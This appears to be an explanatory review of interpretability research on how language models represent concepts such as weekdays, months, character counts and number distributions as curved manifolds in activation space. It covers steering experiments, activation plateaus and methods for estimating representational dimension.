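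This does not show that the models add by rotating around the ring. In the later work described above, Llama-3.1-8B added ordinary decimal numbers instead. Feucht and colleagues located the addition in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, but a ring for the answer appears reliably at that token only from layers 22 to 25. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the MLP block, do most of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the block's other neurons to zero left it at 86 percent. The two sets of results are compatible because the model can read the starting month from a ring and still calculate with other features. The finding about addition covers only Llama-3.1-8B, and Mistral may work differently.

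A model can also have rings without being able to do the arithmetic. GPT-2 has rings, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions.

A later paper, *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025), plotted Mistral's representations of weekdays and months in three dimensions instead of two. The rings also rise and fall along the third component, which a two-dimensional plot hides.

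### When distance along a curve matches distance between values

Modell and colleagues developed a theory of what such bent shapes preserve. They define a feature as a set of values $Z$ with a distance $d$ between them, such as the dates of the year and the number of days between them. Their first hypothesis is that a continuous, one-to-one map $\phi$ assigns each value a vector of length one. If this holds and $Z$ is closed and bounded, the vectors have the same topology as the values. A cycle of dates becomes a loop and a timeline becomes an open curve, however much they bend.

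The second hypothesis concerns nearby values. Their cosine similarity should depend only on the distance between them, and should fall as that distance grows:

$$\phi(z)\cdot\phi(z') = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big), \qquad g'(0) < 0$$

Two vectors of length one with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart. For a small distance $d$, the similarity is about $1 + g'(0)\,d^2$, so the vectors are about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d$ apart. Adding up many small steps gives the main theorem. If a path through the values has length $L$, the corresponding path through activation space has length

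$$\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L$$

The shortest route along the curve therefore corresponds to the shortest route between the values, up to a choice of unit.

For example, if the twelve months are evenly spaced on a flat circle of radius one, months $d$ steps apart have cosine similarity $\cos(\pi d/6) \approx 1 - \pi^2d^2/72$. So $g'(0) = -\pi^2/72$, and each month corresponds to a length of $\pi/6$, or about 0.52. The path along the circle from January to July has length $6 \times \pi/6 = \pi$, half the circumference, while the straight line between them has length 2.

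Now bend the ring through four dimensions, with $\theta$ as the angle in the year:

$$\phi(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos3\theta,\ \sin3\theta)$$

The cosine similarity is 0.43 for months one step apart, −0.25 for two steps, 0 for three and 0.25 for four, so January is more similar to May than to March. The curve still covers the same length every month, so distance along it correctly reflects how far apart two months are. Cosine similarity between distant values can therefore mislead even when the curve represents them faithfully.

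The tests used colour names and dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. Modell and colleagues estimated distances along each curve by linking every point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route through the links. The estimated distance between two dates had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them. Colours roughly followed the colour wheel, but the evidence that distances along the curve matched distances around the wheel was weak.

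The years were in almost perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99), but recent years were further apart than early ones. The distances fitted well (correlation 0.99) when the researchers placed each year at $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. The researchers tried the logarithm after the ordinary scale had failed on the same data, so the close fit describes those data rather than confirming a prediction.

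The method has other weaknesses. For the text embeddings, distances matched only after PCA removed all but a few dimensions, and the discarded dimensions often had clear structure too. The links can also create shortcuts. In the four-dimensional example, linking each month to its four nearest neighbours would connect January directly to May.

### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a model calculating with a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, continues text that has a fixed maximum line width. Tokens don't include their length. To break a line correctly, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, infer the maximum width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word fits. Haiku does this accurately by the third line for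 widths from 15 to 150 characters.

The researchers averaged the activations after the second layer for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance among the 150 averages. Within these six dimensions, the counts lie in order on a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three. A linear regression on the residual stream after the first layer also predicts the count very well ($R^2 = 0.985$), which on its own might suggest that a single direction represents the count.

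Representing a single number on a curve in six dimensions is a compromise between using one dimension and using 150. On a straight line, 150 counts would either be too close to tell apart or reach very far from the origin, and transformers rescale activations in a way that removes differences in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A bent curve can fit more length into a few dimensions. For example, the four-dimensional ring above is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, times as long as the flat one, even though all its points are equally far from the origin, so it can hold more distinguishable values.

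Bending also produces the odd pattern of similarities seen in that example. In Haiku, the vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for counts somewhat further apart have negative similarity, and those for still more distant counts have positive similarity again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing. They reproduced it by starting with 150 vectors on a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and keeping the five dimensions that best preserved the similarities. They attribute ringing to fitting a long sequence into a few dimensions.

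The model next compares the count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. It does so with attention heads, the parts of an attention module that decide how much one token draws on another. A head multiplies the activation $h$ at the current token by a matrix $W_Q$ and the activation $h'$ at an earlier token by a matrix $W_K$. The dot product of the results is the attention score:

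$$\text{score} = (W_Qh)\cdot(W_Kh')$$

A flat circle illustrates how this can detect the end of a line. Suppose the count $i$ is at angle $\omega i$, the width $k$ is at angle $\omega k$, and the matrices rotate one circle relative to the other by $\omega\varepsilon$. The score is then $\cos\big(\omega(k-i-\varepsilon)\big)$, which is highest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$, so it would keep growing with the count and have no peak near the end of the line.

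Haiku's heads do something similar with the bent curves for counts and widths. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a width have a cosine of at most about 0.25, but after multiplication by one head's matrices, each count's direction lines up almost perfectly with that of a slightly larger width. This head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

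A single attention head can't precisely represent the number of characters remaining, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses sets of roughly three heads with different offsets. Each head's output varies almost along a line, but the sum of the outputs in a set traces a curve in two dimensions, with the character counts evenly spaced along it.

Late in the model, that number and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. On real text, such a boundary ranked a position that needed a line break above one that did not 91 percent of the time.

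Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional character-count subspace made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the model was 42 characters into a line of at most 50 and had to break it before "aluminum". Replacing only the part of the activation in this subspace with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

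The researchers also used the mechanism to find inputs that would mislead the model. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 other two-character strings tested lowered the probability of a break only moderately. Those with large effects mostly came from code or served as delimiters. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects.

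Unlike the ring of months in Llama, this curve is part of the calculation. Some steps are still unexplained, including how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

### Comparing candidate shapes

People can easily see a circle in a plot when they expect one. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, *supervised multi-dimensional scaling*, that scores several shapes on the same activations. Each shape is defined by a rule for the distance $d(y_i,y_j)$ between two labels. If dates run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, the rule for a line is $|y_i-y_j|$, which puts 1 January and 31 December as far apart as possible. The rule for a circle is the straight-line distance between two points on its edge, which puts those two days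 together. For clusters, the distance is 0 within a category and 1 between categories.

The method then looks for a linear projection $W$ to three dimensions that reproduces the chosen distances, by minimizing

$$\sum_{i<j}\Big(\lVert W(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\Big)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the activation for label $y_i$. The score is the *stress*, the remaining error on examples not used for fitting, relative to the size of the target distances. The shape with the lowest stress wins.

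Tiblias and colleagues compared how well seven shapes fitted concepts in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The prompts described three people and gave a time for each, as in "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", then asked for one of the names. Dates fitted a circle best when the question was who came first. When the question was who was born in spring, the same dates fitted clusters best at the end of the prompt. So a concept's shape can depend on the question and on the token at which researchers measure it. Durations from one day to four years fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, as did frequencies from daily to once every six years. But the labels in these two datasets were spaced roughly logarithmically, which could have produced the result. For cities around the world, a sphere fitted better than a flat map.

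The winning margins were often small, and the researchers had to resample the data hundreds of times to establish a ranking. Low stress shows only that some projection of the activations has the shape. For instance, a linear map can place seven weekday centroids on a perfect ring even if they are all equally far apart and so form no ring before the projection. Randomly shuffled labels gave much higher stress, which rules out fitting to pure noise but not this possibility. Comparing distances before the projection, or leaving some dates out of the fitting, would help to determine whether the shape exists in the original activations or only in the projection.

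Adding noise to the fitted subspace in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B lowered the model's accuracy, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model evidently depends on the information in the fitted subspace, but noise would destroy that information whether it lay on a circle or in clusters.

### Why text produces rings and ripples

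Language models learn from text, in which January appears near February more often than near August. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved that regularities of this kind can fix the shape of a concept in simple word-embedding models. Such models learn one vector per word from a table of associations,

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

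where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their individual frequencies. Earlier work had shown that the principal components of the word vectors are the leading eigenvectors of this table, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Suppose the association between two months depends only on the number of months between them. This is called translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount changes nothing. Writing the association as $C(i-j)$, one can check that a cosine wave around the year is an eigenvector:

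$$\sum_j C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12} = \lambda_k\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{12}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_m C(m)\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12}$$

The same holds for sine waves, with the same eigenvalue. The cosine and sine waves with one cycle per year ($k=1$) give two coordinates that together form a circle. Waves with two or more cycles per year add ripples in further dimensions.

In Wikipedia, the association between two months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them, which makes the slowest wave the strongest. For example, if the association shrinks by a factor of $e$ over half a year, the second wave has about 27 percent of the first one's variance and the third about 12 percent, using the formula for a finely divided calendar. A two-dimensional plot therefore shows a circle, and adding a third dimension shows the weaving that Modell and colleagues saw.

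Historical years do not wrap around, so the same theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. For places on a map, it predicts leading components that vary slowly from region to region. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted patterns in word embeddings and in large language models. The symmetry is only approximate, though. If it held exactly for years, they would be evenly spaced along their curve, but in GPT-2 they are not.

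The ring does not depend on sentences that mention two months. After the researchers erased all associations between months from the table, word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. They left out "May" because it is also a common verb. The remaining information comes from other seasonal words. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". With thousands of seasonal words in the table, erasing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes the leading eigenvectors.

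Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, obtained the ring in a different kind of network. They trained an autoencoder on lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. The network compresses each list into a much smaller number of coordinates, $m$, and then restores it. Because there are more words than coordinates, the directions representing the words overlap, and each word affects how the network restores the others. This interference, which researchers had mostly treated as noise, can help when words often occur together. The presence of "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so overlapping directions make it easier to restore both.

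Overlap also allows smaller weights. If every word has its own direction of length one, the squared weights add up to about 10,000, compared with only 200 if the words are projected onto the best 200-dimensional subspace. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the shared subspace. In the trained network, the months formed a circle, with seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with.

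In a test with twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, autoencoders with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a ring. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, they were all perpendicular. An autoencoder is trained only to copy its input, and perpendicular directions allow it to do that perfectly. Extra dimensions do not have this effect in the word embeddings of Karkada and colleagues, because the dot products of those embeddings must match the associations in the text. Whether a ring survives in a larger model may therefore depend on the training objective as well as the data.

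### Shapes that come from the task

Some shapes arise without any correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the direction, such as north-west, between pairs of the 1,000 largest American cities. Each pair occurred only once, so no cities appeared together more often than others. The network still arranged the cities as a map, because it needs their coordinates to calculate its answers. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the rest with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the map's two dimensions reduced the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing only those two reduced it to 22 percent.

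The distinction helps explain the earlier cases. Text statistics alone can produce a ring of weekdays, which would explain why GPT-2 has one even though it can't do weekday arithmetic. The character count in Haiku looks more like the map of cities, because no word in the text stands for being 42 characters into a line, and the model needs the count to end the line in the right place.

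## Do models use the space between the observed points?

The centroids of the seven weekdays are consistent with both a continuous ring and seven separate clusters arranged in a circle. Researchers usually draw the ring with a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through every given point, so the stretch between Monday and Tuesday may come from the fitting method rather than the model. The stretch is more likely to be part of the model's representation if activations from natural inputs fall there, if outputs change gradually as activations move along the curve, or if moving activations off the curve gives worse results, such as outputs the model would never produce by itself.

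### One curve for activations, another for outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt in layer 28 of 32, just before the model answers. The Wednesday centroid is the average activation over all questions whose correct answer is Wednesday, so the ring of weekday centroids represents answers rather than the days named in the questions. After reducing the activations to 64 principal components, they fitted closed splines to weekdays and months and open ones to letters and ages.

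They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens. The distance between two such lists $p$ and $q$ is the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert\sqrt p-\sqrt q\rVert$$

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. If the model were always certain, any two days would be at distance 1 and the outputs would form no ring. They do form one, because the model leaves a little probability on the days next to its answer.

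Distances along the activation curve closely matched distances along the output curve, up to a change of scale, which Wurgaft and colleagues call an approximate isometry. Straight-line distances between activations matched less well (second column of the table). The other columns come from the steering experiments described below. Each cell gives the number for the curve first and the straight line second, except in the last column, where the first number is for a path fitted to the outputs.

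| Task | Correlation with output distances | Departure from the output curve | Fit to the activation curve ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

We can learn little from the correlations about the space between weekdays. The researchers added four points between each pair of centroids to study this space, but they took the points from the two splines, not from real prompts. When they studied ages, they used only the 91 observed averages.

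### Steering along the curve and across it

The steering experiments moved the activation from one value's centroid, $h_a$, to another's, $h_b$, along two paths:

$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_a + t\,h_b, \qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_a + t\,u_b\big)$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1, $s$ is the spline, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the positions of the two values along it. Wurgaft and colleagues call the second method *manifold steering*. They inserted 50 points from each path into the model and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved through the values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between values that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single value.

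They scored each path by adding up the distances from its outputs to the nearest points on the output curve. The straight line's score was about 2.8 times as high on average. They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line but ended closer to the activation curve, as the last column of the table shows.

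These results favour the curve over the straight line, but they don't show that the model uses the points between neighbouring days. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, which the straight line misses, so the curve would score better even if the model had only seven separate states arranged in a circle. The score also doesn't measure timing. An output that stays at Monday and then switches abruptly to Tuesday scores well because it is always close to the output curve. Comparing the curve with a path of straight segments from each day to the next would be more informative. Part of the gap may also arise because manifold steering changed only the 64 principal components, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation.

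The method also works for surfaces. The researchers assigned unrelated nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with 2,048 words from a random walk over the grid. Steering along one dimension of the fitted surface changed one coordinate of the predicted position and hardly affected the other. The grid exists only in the prompt, so associations between the nouns in the training data can't explain this result.

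A small video model trained on the simulated car in a valley gives better evidence about intermediate points, because the car can be anywhere along the track. Following the curve between two positions produced images of a car moving smoothly up the hill, while following the straight line produced blurred images and then a sudden jump. The correlations (0.99 for the curve and 0.06 for the line) are less independent than those for language, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from distances between activations.

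Manifold steering has since been tried in free text. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, sampled points along splines for days and years, including between centroids, and checked what four language models wrote. Manifold steering was competitive with the best alternatives, but no method consistently beat prompting the model. The test measures whether the text mentions the concept and whether the samples cover its range of values, so a point between Monday and Tuesday can pass if the model writes about either day. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, find paths without labelled centroids or a prescribed order, which leaves fewer choices to the analyst.

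### Activation plateaus

How the output responds to a small change also depends on where in the model researchers make it. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts that differ only in the last token and recorded the activations $A$ and $B$ after the first layer. They then moved in a straight line from $A$ to $B$ and measured

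$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A+\alpha(B-A))\rVert$$

where $F$ is the rest of the model up to the last layer. When one prompt ended in "was very" and the other in "was in", the output hardly changed at first, then changed sharply, then hardly changed again. The flat stretches are called *activation plateaus*. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was nearly even.

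Plateaus develop during training. In models with random weights, the change was close to even, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. Gemma was an exception in these tests, but *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models by rotating activations without changing their length.

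*Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. The more layers there were between the intervention and the measurement, the flatter the plateaus and the sharper the boundary. Holding the outputs of the MLP blocks constant removed the plateaus completely, while doing the same for the attention modules made little difference. Each layer seems to pull activations a little further towards one side of the boundary, and these shifts accumulate.

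Error correction is one possible reason for the plateaus. A model that stores many features in overlapping directions needs to suppress small amounts of interference while preserving the features themselves. It should then be more sensitive to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push split between two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this with directions for concepts such as wealth and gender. They modelled the response using an exponent $p$, which is 2 if no direction is special. If two directions are equally sensitive, a push split evenly between them must go $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as far to leave the plateau as a push along either one. The wealth and gender directions gave $p = 2.4$, or about 6 percent further, while random directions gave values of about 2. This small difference fits the idea that plateaus filter out noise.

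### Steps around the weekday ring

Gupta and colleagues tested the weekday ring by looking for plateaus. They fitted a spline as Wurgaft and colleagues did, but to layer 2 activations at the token that names the day, so almost the whole model still processed the altered activation. As they moved the activation around the ring in equal steps, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. This difference grew from layer to layer.

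They also calculated the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of the layer-28 activation changes per small change in each entry of the layer-2 activation. The square root of the sum of its squared entries measures overall sensitivity across all directions. On the ring and in the plane around it, this number had seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extended from the centre like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title.

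The size of the effect depends on the direction of movement. Along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at the days themselves, Mistral 6.7 times and GPT-2 XL 1.3 times. For all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01, so in GPT-2 XL the pattern appears almost exclusively along the ring.

To test whether the steps simply reflect the seven names of days in the vocabulary, the researchers excluded those names from the output. The effect became smaller, but the seven peaks remained. They also appeared in random sets of other tokens.

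### Searching for values between the days

Time of day is an obvious candidate for what the arcs between days might represent, but it shifts a weekday's activation only slightly. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" shift the activation towards the previous day, and later times shift it towards the next. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this with clock times, and the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

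They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or 1.2 minutes. Moving it the same distance along a direction for early and late times, outside the ring, made the prediction up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day along directions outside the ring.

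Another candidate was uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the wording became more balanced, the activation at the final full stop moved towards the centre of the ring along one day's spoke. With an even split, it was 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre, but its angle to the nearest spoke had hardly changed. When the wording favoured the other day, most activations were on that day's spoke instead. Averaging the two groups would give a point between the spokes even though few activations are there. The evidence is weakest for the arcs between neighbouring days, which matter most, because the two groups were too close together there to separate cleanly.

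The broadest search used 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day. Many of the activations fell between the centroids, because the points for a single day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days are 0.90 radii apart. The researchers then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters, which shows that the preceding text mostly shifts all seven days together. An activation can therefore lie between the overall averages for Monday and Tuesday without lying between Monday and Tuesday as they appear in its own context. This search covers only tokens that name a day, where an intermediate value is perhaps least likely.

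From the steps and these searches, Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are discrete states.

### Where the two studies disagree

The measurements themselves are compatible. Gupta and colleagues repeated their sweep on the arithmetic questions used by Wurgaft and colleagues and found both patterns in the same model.

| Activation changed in Llama-3.1-8B | What it represents | Response around the ring |
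|---|---|---|
| Token naming the day, layer 2 | The day in the question | Steps |
| Last token, layer 28 | The answer | Smooth |

The ring of days named in the question and the ring of answers are different. Steering the day in the question produced the intended answer about 70 percent of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. Steering the last token did not work until layer 18. The ring of answers can therefore be smooth even if the ring of named days is stepped.

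Researchers disagree about what the smooth response means. Wurgaft and colleagues take it as evidence that activations and outputs reflect the same underlying geometry, and propose using positions along such curves as the units for explaining what a model does. Gupta and colleagues reply that a gradual change in a late layer almost automatically produces a gradual change in probability, because the layer is so close to the output.

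Smooth behaviour after a late intervention is weak evidence that a concept is continuous. Suppose the output depends only on the log-odds of Monday over Tuesday, and these fall evenly from 4 to −4 along a path. The probability of Monday is then 98, 88, 50, 12 and 2 percent at five evenly spaced points. The same would happen with "cat" and "dog", which have no natural midpoint.

Steps after an early intervention are not conclusive either. They show that later layers respond similarly to a range of activations, which could be because the model has discrete states or because it removes noise around any familiar activation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of plateaus is unclear and that low sensitivity may not reliably identify activations that occur naturally. Their stronger evidence is that they found neither natural inputs nor any effect on the predicted hour between the days.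 Neither finding contradicts the curve's advantage over a straight line, which they did not test.

### Beliefs about numbers

The question is easier to settle for a concept whose intermediate values are also possible inputs. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers call the model's inferred distribution its *belief*, and the set of activations for a family of such distributions a *belief manifold*.

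With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth curve. A second curve, roughly at right angles to the first, represented different standard deviations. Linear probes trained to recognize each mean also changed gradually from one mean to the next. A probe that distinguished 300 from 350 was less accurate on more distant pairs of means, so no single direction represented the mean over the whole range.

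The researchers then steered activations in the last layer from a mean of 300 towards 700. On the straight line, the output reached a mean of 500 with a standard deviation well above 100. On a spline through the averages, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100. The difference is between expecting numbers around 500 and being unsure whether to expect 300 or 700. In the extreme case of an even mixture of those two distributions, the mean would also be 500, but the standard deviation would be

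$$\sqrt{100^2 + 200^2} \approx 224$$

This intervention is also close to the output, so its smoothness alone would prove little. But a list with a mean of 500 is an ordinary prompt, so researchers can compare the steered output with the output for that prompt. No ordinary prompt allows the same comparison for the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday. The averages used to draw the curve are 50 apart and include 500, so steering to 500 does not test whether the curve predicts activations that were not used to fit it. Researchers could test this by leaving out some of the averages when fitting the curve.

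Belief manifolds also show that an intermediate value differs from uncertainty between two values. When a list's mean switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's activations did not follow the curve of constant standard deviation. The mean of its output adjusted quickly, but the standard deviation first rose and took about 300 more tokens to return to normal. Uncertainty about weekdays likewise moved activations inwards rather than around the ring.

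Colour and temperature have real intermediate values too. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that a model's colour names and descriptions of temperature changed smoothly as they steered between centroids. Running the early-layer sweep on one of these concepts would help explain the weekday result. If colours also changed in steps, the steps would probably come from how models suppress noise. If they changed smoothly, the case for seven discrete weekdays would be stronger.

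## How is the dimension of a set of activations estimated?

The *global dimension* of a set of activations is the number of directions needed to contain the whole set. Its *local dimension*, or intrinsic dimension, is the number of coordinates needed to describe movement within it. A circle, for example, has global dimension two and local dimension one.

Bending can increase the number of directions that a set of activations spans without changing its local dimension. For example, the curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku has a local dimension of one but spreads over about six directions.

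### Counting directions in a spectrum

Measures of global dimension start from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, known as the spectrum. Rank counts the eigenvalues that are not zero. Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, point out that rank is too sensitive to noise: adding even a tiny amount of random noise to a set of vectors almost certainly raises its rank to the maximum. Researchers therefore use softer counts:

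- A *variance threshold* gives the smallest number of principal components that together hold a chosen share of the variance, often 90 percent.
- The *participation ratio* is $\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$.
- *Stable rank* is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, $\sum_i\lambda_i/\lambda_1$.
- *Effective rank* is $\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$, where $p_i$ is the share of direction $i$. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, which is largest when they are all equal. The original definition uses shares of the singular values, which are proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. A variant uses shares of the variance, $\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$.

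If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the last three measures all give $D$. For the eigenvalues 16, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, they give different values.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Six nonzero eigenvalues | 6 |
| 90 percent threshold | 16 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 22 of 24 | 4 |
| 95 percent threshold | 23 of 24 | 5 |
| Participation ratio | 24² / 276 | 2.1 |
| Stable rank | 24 / 16 | 1.5 |
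| Effective rank, singular values | Shares 0.4, 0.2 and four of 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Effective rank, variance | Shares 2/3, 1/6 and four of 1/24 | 3.0 |

The results differ because the measures weight weak directions differently. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, which gives strong directions more influence, while taking square roots does the opposite. The participation ratio cannot exceed the rank. If it is rounded to a whole number, that number of leading components typically explains 70 to 80 percent of the variance, according to Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. In the example, the first two components explain 83 percent.

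Stable rank depends heavily on the strongest direction. With one eigenvalue of 100 and fifty of 0.1, the stable rank is 1.05, but the effective rank based on singular values is about 21. *Representations Have Trajectories* (Gowda and Mittal, 2026) therefore classified a network as having collapsed to a single direction during training only if both measures were close to one.

The estimate also depends on the choice of coordinates. Whitening the six-dimensional example would make all its eigenvalues equal, so every measure in the table would give 6. Small samples also bias the estimate, and corrections exist for this.

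### Counting neighbours

Local dimension can be estimated from how quickly a ball around one point fills up as it grows. Suppose points are spread evenly. Doubling the radius doubles the number of points inside if they lie on a line, quadruples it if they lie on a sheet, and multiplies it by eight if they fill a solid. In $d$ dimensions, the number $n(r)$ within radius $r$ grows as $r^d$, so

$$d = \frac{\ln\big(n(r_2)/n(r_1)\big)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

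For example, if 10 points lie within a distance of 1 from a given point and 80 lie within a distance of 2, the estimated dimension is $d = \ln 8/\ln 2 = 3$. Curvature has little effect on the estimate when these distances are small.

The mathematical definition takes this to the limit. Let $P_x(r)$ be the probability that an activation lies within distance $r$ of $x$. The *pointwise dimension* at $x$ is

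$$d(x) = \lim_{r\to0}\frac{\ln P_x(r)}{\ln r}$$

With a finite sample, nobody can take the limit, because below the distance to the nearest neighbour there is nothing left to count.

Most estimators used on neural networks fix the number of neighbours and measure their distances. Let $T_i$ be the distance from a point to its $i$-th nearest neighbour. Given $T_k$, each of the $k-1$ closer neighbours lies within a fraction $u$ of that distance with probability $u^d$. The average of $\ln(T_k/T_i)$ should then be $1/d$. The *maximum-likelihood estimator*, which Levina and Bickel introduced in 2004, inverts this average:

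$$\hat d_{\text{MLE}} = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_i}\right]^{-1}$$

If a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0, the logarithms of 2.0 divided by each of the other distances are 0.69, 0.36 and 0.16. Their average is 0.40, and the estimated dimension is the reciprocal, 2.5. An estimate from one point is very uncertain, so researchers usually average the logarithms over all points before taking the reciprocal.

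*TwoNN*, introduced by Facco and colleagues in 2017, uses only the first two neighbours of each of $N$ points. The ratio $q_i = T_2/T_1$ at point $i$ exceeds a value $m \ge 1$ with probability $m^{-d}$, which leads to

$$\hat d_{\text{TwoNN}} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i}$$

If five points have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.5, the logarithms add up to 2.0 and the estimate is again 2.5. Replacing $N$ with $N-1$ removes a small bias and gives 2.0. The difference is negligible with thousands of points.

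TwoNN assumes that density is constant only out to each point's second-nearest neighbour. This suits unevenly sampled data, but at such short distances noise can hide the underlying shape. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, placed 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions and added random noise. The spiral is one-dimensional, but TwoNN estimated a dimension of 2.99.

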